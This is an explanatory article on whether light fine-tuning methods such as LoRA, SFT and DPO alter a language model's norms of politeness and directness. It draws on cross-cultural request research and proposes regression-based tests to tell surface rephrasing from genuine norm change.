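# How deeply can light fine-tuning change a language model's norms of politeness and directness?

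## What are conversational pragmatics and light fine-tuning?

Conversational pragmatics is the study of how the meaning and social effect of what people say depend on the speaker, the listener and the situation. A person who wants a window closed can say "Close the window", "Could you close the window?" or "It's cold in here". Any of these may work, but few people would say the first to a stranger on a train. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make requests, refuse, apologise and pay compliments, and they learn how to do so in training. Light fine-tuning is a short, cheap round of further training that can change how they do these things. It is an open question whether such training changes a model's sense of what suits a situation or only the words it uses.

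### Requests, face and norms

A speech act is something done by speaking, such as requesting or apologising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* separates the content of an utterance from its force. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share a content, that the door is shut, but the first has the force of a question, the second a command and the third an assertion. The requests about the window have the same force but different literal content: an instruction, a question about ability and a remark about the temperature. The hearer has to work out the request from the context. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about "Can you open the window?", which in some contexts is a question about ability.

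Directness is how openly an utterance states what the speaker wants, ranging from a command to a hint. Mitigation is wording that softens the act, such as "please", "maybe", or a reason given in advance. "I've got a cold, so close the window, please" is still a command, but with two softeners. Because directness and mitigation vary separately, linguists code them separately, most often with a scheme from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project (CCSARP). Indirectness is also distinct from politeness. The linguist Geoffrey Leech held that it can even make an utterance more impolite, as Culpeper (2015) recalls in *Geoffrey Leech, 1936-2014*. An example is "It's cold in here", said with a glare at whoever opened the window.

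The best-known explanation of why people soften requests comes from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). It is based on face, which combines the wish to be approved of (positive face) and the wish not to be imposed on (negative face). A request to close the window threatens the hearer's negative face, and "could you" reduces the threat by giving the hearer a way to refuse, if only a nominal one. A compliment attends to positive face. According to the eLanguages teaching page *social interaction and face*, Brown and Levinson claim that the details of face differ between cultures but that politeness everywhere depends on preserving it. Not everyone accepts such a universal theory. In *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi attributes the lack of an agreed definition of politeness to a constant tension between what is universal and what is specific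 to a particular language.

A pragmatic norm is a regular link between the social situation and how a speaker carries out a speech act. Haugh, Kádár and Terkourafi (2021), in their *Introduction* to a handbook of the field, describe norms as "common or preferred ways of using language". This covers both statistical norms, which concern what people most often do, and moral norms, which concern what people say one should do. The distinction also applies to language models. A model may usually write blunt requests but pick a gentle one when a user asks which would be proper. In that case, the model's judgements about requests are poor evidence of how it usually writes them.

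In 1983, Leech and Jenny Thomas drew a further distinction, between pragmalinguistic and sociopragmatic knowledge, that is central to the question of depth. Pragmalinguistic knowledge is knowledge of the available forms, or in Leech's words "the particular resources which a given language provides for conveying particular illocutions" (an illocution is a speech act). A learner of English who has never met "would you mind" lacks some of this knowledge. Sociopragmatic knowledge is knowledge of when each form is appropriate, which a learner lacks if they know the phrase but use it to ask a brother for the salt.

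Results from the CCSARP show that speakers of two languages with similar forms for making requests can differ in when they use them. The project asked speakers of several languages to complete short written dialogues. McConachy and Spencer-Oatey report in *Cross-cultural and Intercultural Pragmatics* that almost nobody in any group chose the most direct type of request when asking someone on the same street for a lift home. When telling a roommate to clean up a kitchen the roommate had left in a mess, about 75% of the Spanish speakers chose that type, against 10% of the Australian English speakers. Both languages have commands and softer forms, so a difference in available forms cannot explain the gap. A general Spanish preference for directness cannot explain it either, because it should have shown up in the request for a lift too. The groups differed in how they thought someone should speak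 to a roommate who had left a mess.

Cultures can also differ in how much the choice of wording depends on the situation. McConachy and Spencer-Oatey describe a 1986 study by Hill, Ide and colleagues that compared the phrases Japanese and American respondents would use to borrow a pen from various people. Both groups varied their phrases with the other person's role, but the Japanese choices followed the relationship much more closely, while many of the American phrases suited a wide range of people. Context weighting is how strongly the choice of wording depends on power, social distance and the size of the imposition.

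A count of polite phrases is therefore weak evidence of a language model's politeness norms. Culpeper complains that too many studies of politeness only identify strategies, when they should also compare the forms with what is typical of the situation. A model that starts to write "could you possibly" in every request has changed its wording, but it may not have learned anything about when to be careful.

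### From pretraining to an assistant

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It learns to do this in pretraining, on a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. It may write deferential requests if the text looks like a letter to a landlord, and rude ones if it looks like a quarrel in a novel.

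Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, which begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and ends with preference training, in which it learns from comparisons between replies. The resulting model is called an instruct model.

SFT has a simple objective. For a prompt $x$ and an example reply $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training adjusts the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) to maximise

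$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it, summed over all the examples. If the example reply is "Could you close the window?", training raises the probability of "Could" after the scenario, then of "you" after "Could", and so on. Every token counts alike, and no term in the formula refers to politeness or to the relationship between the speakers. If every example softens its request, "always soften" fits the data as well as "soften with strangers" does. Only examples that vary the situation can separate the two rules.

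Preference training starts from pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict the labels. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. A coefficient, $\beta$, sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The policy (the model's distribution over replies) that best solves the RLHF problem has a known form: the reference model's probability for each reply, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

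$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply and is expensive to estimate. But the standard model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies. Both replies answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss that direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises. It is easiest to read with a shorthand, $\Delta(y)$, for how far training has shifted the log-probability of a reply $y$ away from the reference model's:

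$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the other one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The term $\Delta(y_w)$ is zero when both models give the preferred reply the same probability, and it rises as training makes that reply more likely. $\Delta(y_l)$ is the same quantity for the dispreferred reply. Their difference measures how much more likely training has made the preferred reply relative to the other. The coefficient $\beta$ scales this difference, so with a larger $\beta$, a smaller departure from the reference is enough to make the loss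 on a pair small. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, the implied probability that a judge prefers $y_w$. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when this probability is low, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset.

Suppose the prompt describes a stranger on a train, $y_w$ is "Could you close the window?" and $y_l$ is "Close the window". At the start both terms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the question and halves that of the command, the difference between the terms is about 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implied preference rises to 0.535 and the loss falls to 0.626. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting,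 the model's output can degenerate.

Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can fall even while both replies become less likely, provided that the probability of the dispreferred one falls faster. The contrast within the pair matters a good deal for politeness, because DPO shows a model what not to say to the stranger as well as what to say, while SFT shows it only the latter. A second pair, in which the speaker is talking to a sister and the blunt version wins, would teach the model that the better reply depends on the situation. If the softer reply wins in every pair, training gives the model no reason to adjust to the situation.

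### What an adapter trains

Either objective can update every weight in a model, which for a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, is the usual cheap alternative. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the adapter. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns a list of numbers $x$ into another list, $Wx$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds a second path beside it:

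$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx.$$

Matrix $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and matrix $B$ expands those back to full length. The adapter's rank, $r$, limits how many independent directions the correction can take, but not how large it can grow. The constant $\alpha$, divided by $r$, scales the correction so that changing the rank requires less retuning of other settings. $B$ starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

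*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values for one matrix as $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, where $r$ is the rank, compared with $n_{\text{in}} \times n_{\text{out}}$ for the full matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, while its adapter at rank 16 holds 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. Doubling the rank doubles the adapter's size. Experimenters can reduce the trained share of the whole model further by leaving many matrices without adapters. Hu and colleagues adapted only two types of matrix in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and at rank 4 the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

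They chose such a small form because they suspected that the change a model needs to learn a new task has low rank. On their tasks, which included summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, a rank of one or two was sometimes enough. That is encouraging for light fine-tuning in general, but none of those tasks required a model to treat a stranger differently from a friend.

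LoRA specifies which parameters are trained but not the training objective, so an adapter can learn by SFT or DPO. The change is also reversible. Users can merge the product $BA$ into $W$ to speed up inference, then subtract it later to recover the original model. This also restores whatever norms the original weights supported, even if the adapted model showed no sign of them.

### What counts as a deep change

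An experimenter could record how a model makes requests across situations that differ in power, distance and imposition, train an adapter, and record the same situations again. The model may have changed in any of three ways. In a change in surface phrasing, it swaps one formula for another, such as "would you mind" for "can you", but chooses the same strategy in each situation as before. In a default shift, it becomes softer or blunter everywhere by about the same amount. In a change in context weighting, it starts to take more care with a manager than with a friend, for example, where it used to treat them alike. This last change comes closest to the difference between the Spanish and Australian speakers in the messy kitchen. The question is which of these changes a small adapter can produce, and whether they persist across new topics and languages and after the model is told to drop them.

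No published study appears to have used the CCSARP scheme to code a model's requests before and after adapter training. The answer therefore has to be inferred from related work on style, persona, values and cultural knowledge, which makes it less certain.

Most such experiments start with an instruct model, which has already been trained at least once in how to address people. When researchers say that a habit that survives the adapter was "inherited from pretraining", they usually mean pretraining and assistant training together. Separating the two requires a model whose developer has released a copy from each stage. Yu and colleagues used such models to test how well the copy from each stage explains a speaker's intentions. Base models with 7 to 8 billion weights already scored about 6 out of 10, and scores generally rose after SFT and again after DPO. The test measures understanding,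 not how the models would phrase a request themselves, but the results suggest that both kinds of training contribute to what an adapter inherits.

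## How do linguists measure directness and politeness across cultures?

To tell whether a norm has changed or only the wording, a researcher needs to know what people say in situations that differ in known ways. Brown and Levinson proposed which features of a situation should matter, and the CCSARP supplied a scheme for coding what people say. Critics have found fault with both, but many comparisons of requests across languages still use the CCSARP scheme or a variant of it.

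### The weight of a request

Brown and Levinson built their theory on three unrelated languages: English, the Tamil of south India, and Tzeltal, a Mayan language spoken in Mexico. They call an act that runs against someone's face a face-threatening act. A speaker considering one has five options, which *(In)directness of Requesting in Hindi* lists in order. Suppose a student has missed a lecture and wants a classmate's notes. She can ask baldly: "Lend me your notes." She can appeal to the classmate's positive face: "You take the best notes in the class, lend me yours?" She can respect his negative face by making it easy to refuse: "I'm sorry to ask, but could I borrow your notes?" She can go off record by saying "I missed the lecture and I'm lost", which lets both of them act afterwards as if she hadn't asked for anything. Finally, she can keep quiet.

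The greater the threat, the further down this list the speaker should go. Brown and Levinson estimate the threat with a sum:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x.$$

$W_x$ is the weight of the act $x$. $D(S,H)$ is the social distance between the speaker $S$ and the hearer $H$, $P(H,S)$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how large an imposition their culture considers the act to be. Distance is the same in both directions, but power is not. $P$ is low when a professor asks a student for something and high when a student asks a professor.

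With each variable scored from 1 to 5, four requests might come out as follows.

| Request | $D$ | $P$ | $R$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close friend's lecture notes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A professor's lecture notes | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| A close friend's car for a week | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| The time, from a stranger | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Borrowing notes is the same favour whether they belong to a friend or a professor, so the rise from 4 to 9 comes entirely from the relationship. "Lend me your notes" may be enough for the friend, while the professor should get an apology and a question. Asking a friend for the car and asking a stranger for the time both weigh 7, but most English speakers would give the friend a long explanation and the stranger an "excuse me" and a short question. This is a problem for the formula, which predicts equally careful wording for equal weights but doesn't predict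 what kind of care speakers will take.

The formula also gives the three variables equal weight. Brown and Levinson explain cultural differences by the values people assign to these variables. For example, a Spanish speaker may regard a roommate as closer than an Australian does, or cleaning a kitchen as less of an imposition. A researcher could also multiply each variable by a coefficient. If power counted double, the total for the friend's notes would rise from 4 to 5, and the total for the professor's from 9 to 13. Such coefficients would represent context weighting, whereas a default shift would add the same constant to every total.

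Power affects how directly people speak at work. *Exploring the Speech Act of Requesting by German-English Bilinguals in Workplace Scenarios* (Joo, 2024) describes a study by Fischer of how airline crews correct each other's errors. Captains tended to give commands, while first officers preferred to hint. The most effective corrections were fairly direct requests with an explanation.

### Coding a request

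Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Elite Olshtain described the CCSARP's method in 1984, and Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper published its fuller results in a book in 1989. The project collected its data with a discourse completion task (DCT). Each item briefly describes a situation, such as a student wanting to borrow a classmate's notes, and leaves a blank for the speaker's words. In the original items, the hearer's reply usually followed the blank, so respondents could see that the request would succeed.

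Coders divide each answer into three parts. The alerter gets the hearer's attention, such as a name or "excuse me". The head act is the smallest piece that could make the request by itself. Supportive moves are the explanations, apologies and promises around it. Coders then assign the head act to one of nine strategies, ordered from most to least direct.

| Level | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
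| Direct | 1. Mood derivable (usually an imperative) | Move your car. |
| Direct | 2. Explicit performative | I'm asking you to move your car. |
| Direct | 3. Hedged performative | I'd like to ask you to move your car. |
| Direct | 4. Obligation statement | You'll have to move your car. |
| Direct | 5. Want statement | I wish you'd move your car. |
| Conventionally indirect | 6. Suggestory formula | How about moving your car? |
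| Conventionally indirect | 7. Query preparatory | Could you move your car? |
| Hint | 8. Strong hint | Your car is in my way. |
| Hint | 9. Mild hint | I have to leave for work in five minutes. |

A query preparatory asks about a condition the request depends on, such as the hearer's ability or willingness. A strong hint mentions part of what the speaker wants, here the car, and a mild hint mentions none of it.

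Linguists code mitigation separately. Internal modification changes the head act itself, with downgraders that soften it ("please", "possibly", "a bit") or upgraders that sharpen it ("right now", a swear word). External modification adds supportive moves. Karpava (2025) lists seven softening moves in *The Effect of L1 Linguistic and Cultural Background on L2 Pragmatic Competence*, including the grounder, which gives a reason, and the disarmer, which raises the hearer's likely objection first.

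Suppose a respondent writes: "Maya, I was ill on Monday. I know you hate lending your notes, but do you think I could possibly borrow them for a bit? I'll buy you a coffee." A coder would proceed in this order:

1. Mark "Maya" as the alerter.
2. Find the head act, which is "do you think I could possibly borrow them for a bit?" Everything else could go and the request would survive.
3. Assign the strategy. The speaker asks whether borrowing is possible, so this is a query preparatory, number 7.
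4. Note the perspective. "I could borrow" describes the speaker's action, while "you could lend" would have described the hearer's. Avoiding "you" softens the request slightly, because it does not name the person who has to do something.
5. List the internal modification: "do you think" consults the hearer, "possibly" allows for a refusal, "for a bit" makes the favour smaller, and "could" replaces the plainer "can". All four are downgraders.
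6. List the external modification: a grounder (the illness), a disarmer (Maya's dislike of lending) and a promise of reward (the coffee).

How a coder labels each part depends on the whole answer. If the respondent had written only "Maya, I was ill on Monday", the coder would have treated the grounder as the head act and recorded a mild hint.

### What speakers of different languages do

Blum-Kulka and House applied the scheme to five languages in the 1989 book. Joo quotes their figures for Australian English and German. An unsigned teaching summary, *Request Strategies Across Languages* (2013), gives rounded figures for Canadian French and Hebrew.

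| Language | Direct | Conventionally indirect | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian English | under 10% | 82.4% | 7.8% |
| German | 20.5% | 76.7% | 2.8% |
| Canadian French | 24% | 69% | 7% |
| Hebrew | 33% | 59% | 8% |

The fifth group, speakers of Argentinian Spanish, also used conventionally indirect forms in more than half of their requests, so these forms were the most common type in all five groups. Hints were rare in every group, and the groups differed mainly in how often they made direct requests.

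Speakers of different languages use different forms within the most common category. Australian speakers relied on a few routines, mainly "could you", "would you" and "would you mind", according to CARLA's *Australian English Requests*, a teaching page from a language centre at the University of Minnesota. Hebrew has a common impersonal form, *efshar*, roughly "is it possible to". *Request Strategies Across Languages* puts impersonal requests at 30% in Hebrew and 5% in Canadian French. A coder who recorded only the nine strategies would miss these differences in form.

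Averages over all situations can also hide how much people adjust to each one. The same summary reports that Australian speakers varied their directness between situations less than the other four groups did. Speakers of Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish varied theirs widely, asking for small things very directly and for large ones very indirectly.

Linguists have compared German and English more often than most language pairs. House and Kasper found in 1981 that German speakers used 4.6 times as many upgraders as English speakers, while English speakers used 1.5 times as many downgraders as German speakers. These figures, which Joo also quotes, suggest that the two groups differ more in how they modify their requests and complaints than in which strategies they choose.

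In Joo's own study, 17 German-English bilinguals spoke their answers to 12 workplace scenarios, six in each language. All but one had grown up in Germany, and on average they had lived in the United States for about 21 years. The six scenarios in each language combined two degrees of social distance with three levels of power, so that participants addressed a subordinate, an equal or a superior. They were more direct in German than in English, and personality cannot explain the difference because the same people answered in both languages. They also hinted almost only to superiors. In German they seemed even more direct than the Germans in earlier studies, though those studies used different scenarios and Joo's sample was small.

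### Indirectness and politeness

According to CARLA's page, Australians' indirect requests do not make them more polite than other people. An experiment in Blum-Kulka's *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987) supports this. Hebrew and English speakers read descriptions of situations and rated how indirect and how polite several possible requests were in each. Both groups rated hints as the most indirect, with means of 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English, but rated conventionally indirect requests, such as "could you", as the most polite. This contradicts the order of Brown and Levinson's options, in which hinting, or going off record, is the more careful choice.

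Blum-Kulka argues that politeness has to balance clarity against coercion. A command is clear but coercive, while a hint avoids coercion but imposes on the hearer in another way, by leaving them to work out what the speaker wants. "Could you" looks indirect, which spares the hearer's face, yet everyone recognises it at once as a request. The ratings are consistent with this. Conventionally indirect requests scored only 3.0 for indirectness in Hebrew and 2.7 in English, much nearer to commands than to hints, although "could you" is number 7 of the nine strategies. An average strategy number can therefore mislead, because the numbers rank the strategies without measuring the distances between them.

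Clarity may matter more in some cultures than in others. Israeli raters found hints less polite than American raters did. Blum-Kulka connects this with *dugri*, or straight, talk, which Israelis associate with sincerity and solidarity. She left open whether cultures just differ in how they value clarity or whether politeness requires some clarity everywhere. Two languages were too few to settle the question.

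Speakers can be misunderstood when they use a form that the hearer does not recognise. Joo retells a story that House collected from an Englishwoman in Germany. She and her German boyfriend were driving to a lake when she realised that they had no food, and she asked whether he didn't think it would be a rather good idea to stop at the next baker's. She meant this almost as an order, but he took it as a question, answered no and drove on. In House's interviews, English speakers often heard German imperatives as rude, while Germans found English indirectness dishonest.

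*Politeness and In-Directness in Algerian and Russian Classroom Requests* (Saadna, 2024) also argues that directness need not be impolite. Saadna gave a DCT to 95 Algerian and 53 Russian participants. In both groups, students asked teachers indirectly and teachers mostly asked students directly. The groups differed when asking a classmate for a pen, which Algerians did directly and Russians indirectly. The result fits her argument but does not establish it, because a DCT records what people would say, not whether a hearer would find it polite. Blum-Kulka's ratings are better evidence on that point.

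"Please" can make a request clearer as well as more polite. When Blum-Kulka showed people "can you open the window" without any context, half of them thought it could be either a request or a question about ability. When she added "please", all of them read it as a request. If a model uses "please" more often, its requests may therefore be clearer as well as softer.

### Honorifics, recordings and regions

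According to Lim's *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s*, most objections to Brown and Levinson in that decade concerned their claim to universality. Two Japanese linguists, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide, had raised the best-known objection at the end of the 1980s. Matsumoto pointed out that a speaker of Japanese cannot say even "Today is Saturday" without choosing a verb form that suits the listener: *da* with a friend, *desu* in polite company, *de gozaimasu* on very formal occasions. The remark threatens nobody's face, so a theory that treats politeness as a way of softening such threats does not explain the choice. Ide called this kind of politeness discernment (*wakimae*), in which the speaker recognises the relationship and uses the form that convention attaches to it. She contrasted it with volition, in which the speaker picks a strategy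 to achieve something, as in Brown and Levinson's theory.

Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato replied in 2004 that the weight formula still predicts a polite form toward a superior, because distance and power are high enough to make the total large even if the imposition is zero. The arithmetic works, but the act carries no threat, so $W$ then measures the relationship instead, which is close to what Ide had said. A better reply is that Japanese speakers also shift between plain and polite forms within a conversation to sound warmer or more distant, so convention does not dictate every choice.

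In Japanese, *kite kure* and *kite kudasai* are both direct requests to come, built on an imperative. The plain *kure* would offend a superior, but *kudasai* is ordinary courtesy. The nine strategies classify both the same way, so a coder working on Japanese has to record the verb forms separately.

Other critics doubt the DCT because people writing what they would say have time to think and get no reply. In 1996 Leslie Beebe and Martha Clark Cummings compared refusals on the telephone with written refusals of the same request. The spoken refusals were longer, more repetitive and more emotional, but both groups used similar types of formula. On that evidence, a DCT is fairly good for identifying which strategies people have, but poor for studying how they carry them out in speech.

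Karpava's comparison supports the same conclusion. She gave 80 Greek Cypriot students of English eight situations each in a written DCT, an oral role-play and a multiple-choice questionnaire. The students' choice of strategy did not differ significantly overall between speaking and writing. But they sometimes chose to make no request in the role-play and the questionnaire, and never did in the DCT. People tend to fill in a blank on a page. This seriously limits the DCT's use for studying norms, since deciding not to ask is the last of Brown and Levinson's five options.

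Recorded speech can also include utterances that don't fit the existing categories. Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues (2026), in *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?*, recorded German speakers putting together a shelf, some with a human partner and some with a robot arm that researchers secretly controlled. They started from a version of the CCSARP scheme and had to add several categories. Participants said "Moment" ("one moment") with no verb, or answered "What should I do now?" with "You can hold the leg", which looks like a statement about ability but works as an instruction. However, speech is not the only difference between this task and a DCT, since people with their hands full also have good reason to be brief.

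Researchers who use DCTs mostly acknowledge these limits. Joo defends the task on the grounds that it elicits speech acts that rarely appear in recordings and shows what speakers prefer. Saadna adds that it lets researchers control power, distance and imposition while collecting comparable answers in several languages. Recordings rarely capture an Algerian and a Russian making the same request of the same kind of person. The difference between writing and speech also matters less for a chatbot, because its replies are written and researchers can code them with the same categories.

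The labels "German" and "English" also cover people who speak differently from one another. Joo cites a study by Ackermann of several regions of Germany and Switzerland, in which 64% to 81% of requests were conventionally indirect, depending on the region, and directness decreased towards the south. That 17-point spread is about three times the gap between German and Australian English in the 1989 figures, though the two studies used different scenarios. Warga found that Austrians were also less direct than Germans. Gender may matter as well. *Irish English and Variational Pragmatics*, by Barron, compares how Irish and Canadian speakers agree to requests, and also compares men with women. National comparisons still have value, but their results hold for the groups that researchers sampled, often university students.

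### From single requests to exchanges

A request may take several turns or never be stated. *Request Strategies Across Languages* gives the example of someone who asks "Are you free tonight?" and gets the reply "Do you need help with your paper?" The first speaker has received an offer of help without requesting it, so a coder looking for a head act would find little to code.

House, one of the CCSARP's original researchers, addressed this problem with Dániel Kádár in *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (2021). They connect three levels of analysis: expressions such as "please" and "sorry", speech acts, and the longer stretches of talk in which both occur. For speech acts, they use a short, closed list that House developed with Willis Edmondson around 1980. It includes Request, Suggest, Invite, Complain and Apologise, as well as routine acts that open and close conversations, such as Greet and Leave-Take.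 They object to inventing a new speech act for each study, because researchers cannot compare two languages if the categories change with the language.

The list sorts utterances primarily by what they do between the speakers and secondarily by form. "How about cleaning up the kitchen?" and "How about taking a rest?" have the same form, which the CCSARP calls a suggestory formula. House and Kádár classify the first as a Request, because the speaker benefits, and the second as a Suggest, because the hearer does. Their coders also note what each act responds to and what it leads to, so they count "Are you free tonight?" as preparation for a Request, and an offer of help in reply as a response that makes the Request unnecessary.

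This approach suits norms that exist only across turns, such as the Persian custom of taarof, in which people politely refuse an offer before accepting it. It also takes more work, because coders need the whole exchange to judge who benefits, while a DCT supplies a single turn. The nine strategies are still easier to use for comparing how directly people ask for the same thing, but the interactional scheme is better at showing whether they ask, offer or wait.

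## What would show that a norm has changed and not just the wording?

After a coder applies the CCSARP scheme to a model's requests, each request is labeled with a strategy and a situation. An adapter has changed the model's norms if it has changed how the strategy depends on the situation. Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate that dependence, and researchers can use it to distinguish new phrasing from a shift in the model's default strategy or a change in how the model weighs context.

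### An equation for directness

The method is simplest with a yes-or-no outcome, so suppose the coder counts strategies 1 to 5 as direct and the other four as indirect. If $p$ is the probability that the model makes a direct request, the equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_P P + b_D D + b_R R.$$

$P$, $D$ and $R$ are the hearer's power, the social distance and the size of the imposition, as in Brown and Levinson's sum. The left side is the log-odds of a direct request. For example, a probability of 60% gives odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and log-odds of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$. The intercept $a$ sets the general level of directness. Each slope $b$ gives the change in log-odds when its variable rises by one step. Slopes are usually negative, because most speakers are less direct with a superior or about a large favour.

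If an adapter makes a model write "would you mind" where it used to write "can you", the coder labels both as query preparatories, so neither the intercept nor the slopes change. The intercept changes if the model's default shifts, and at least one slope changes if the model weighs context differently. The yes-or-no outcome would miss a switch from "could you" to hints, so an experimenter should also fit the equation with hints as the outcome.

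Here is an example with invented figures, in which only the size of the request varies.

| | Small requests | Large requests | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% direct | 20% direct | 1.79 |
| With Adapter A | 80% direct | 40% direct | 1.79 |
| With Adapter B | 80% direct | 20% direct | 2.77 |

The original model's log-odds of making a direct request are 0.405 for small requests and −1.386 for large ones, a gap of 1.79. Adapter A adds 0.98 to both, so only the intercept moves. Adapter B adds 0.98 for small requests and nothing for large ones, which makes the slope steeper. With Adapter B, the model asks for a pen more bluntly but is as careful as before when asking to borrow a car. This moves it towards the Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish speakers in the CCSARP data, who varied their directness widely with the size of the favour. The overall share of direct requests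 is a misleading measure of this change. If half the scenarios are small requests, Adapter A raises that share from 40% to 60% and Adapter B raises it only to 50%, although only B changes how much the size of the request affects directness.

In this example, percentages and log-odds lead to the same conclusion about Adapter A, since the gap is 40 points before and after training. The two scales can disagree near 0% or 100%. If more training along the same lines added another 0.98 to both log-odds, the model would be direct in 91% of small requests and 64% of large ones. The gap would shrink to 27 points, which would suggest that the size of the favour now had less effect on directness, but the slope in log-odds would stay at 1.79. Neither scale is correct, so a change of slope that appears on only one of them is weak evidence that the norm has changed.

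The intercept also needs careful interpretation, because its value depends on which situation is coded as zero. With Adapter B, the intercept doesn't change if large requests are coded as zero, but it changes by 0.98 if small requests are. A statistics blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), recommends coding a two-level variable as −0.5 and +0.5, so that the intercept describes the average situation. With that coding, Adapter B raises the default by 0.49 and steepens the slope.

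Researchers who study people also have trouble separating what words mean from how speakers weigh their goals. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) examines why British and American listeners interpret words such as "quite" differently. The word might have a weaker meaning in British English, or the British might expect speakers to trade off accuracy, kindness and brevity differently. The team built a mathematical model of those trade-offs and let different parts of it vary between the two countries to see which improved the fit. Varying only the weight on kindness made no difference. Varying only the meaning of "quite" improved the fit considerably, and varying both meanings and weights improved it most. The result for kindness is less secure because the team measured kindness with politeness ratings, which they suspected were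 a poor proxy. But the same procedure suits adapters well. An experimenter can fit the equation with nothing free to change, then with a free intercept, then with free slopes, and conclude that the weighting has changed only if the data can't be explained otherwise.

### Why a default shift is a middle case

A change in how direct a model is by default may be shallow, since the model can produce it by following one crude rule, such as starting every request with "could you". But such a change can also be part of adopting a different norm, because human cultures differ in their defaults. *A cross-cultural study of requests in Chinese and German* reports that German requests were more direct overall than Chinese ones. A model that moved from German to Chinese norms would therefore have to become less direct by default, and that change would not be superficial.

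Cultures can also differ in slope, meaning how much politeness changes with factors such as power. In *Politeness in power-asymmetrical e-mail requests of Korean and American corporate employees*, the Korean employees gave more weight to power than to familiarity when they wrote requests, and this was less true of the Americans. An adapter that made a model equally deferential to everyone would not reproduce the Korean pattern. According to *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), "please" is routine in British English, while Americans often avoid it, particularly when one person has power over the other. An equation predicting the use of "please" would therefore need a different intercept and a different slope for power in each country.

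One scenario cannot reliably reveal either kind of difference. *Politeness and in-directness across cultures* (Ogiermann, 2009) compared English, German, Polish and Russian answers to a scenario that many earlier studies had used. Speakers of all four languages mostly chose conventionally indirect requests, even though linguists have described direct requests as central in Polish and Russian.

The best standard for a default shift is therefore what the target group does in each situation. If that group is more direct by 0.98 everywhere, then only Adapter A has matched it, even though Adapter B has the steeper slope. A model might also produce a steeper slope just by learning to soften any request that follows the word "boss" or "professor". To check, an experimenter can describe the same relationship in words that never appeared in training, such as "the woman who signs your timesheets".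 If the model softens requests to her as much as requests to a boss, it is probably responding to power and not to a keyword.

### Tests beyond the training examples

If an adapter was trained on English requests and its slopes have changed on new requests, further tests can show how far the change extends.

| Test | If the change appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Other speech acts, such as refusals and apologies | The adapter has probably altered how the model weighs relationships in general | The change is specific to requests, or to their formulas |
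| Judging which request suits a situation | The model's understanding has moved along with its writing | The adapter has changed only what the model writes |
| Requests in other languages | The change does not depend on English words | It may depend on them, or the model may write the other language too poorly to show it |
| An instruction to drop the style | The change is more than a style that the model adopts by default | The model can suppress it, as people can |

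In each case, a changed norm should appear as a change in how much the model's politeness varies with the situation. A model that becomes softer specifically when it refuses a superior has carried over something about power, whereas one that softens its refusals and requests alike may only have learned to sound gentle. Human speakers also vary their politeness by speech act and language, so an exact copy of the English pattern in Japanese could be a failure.

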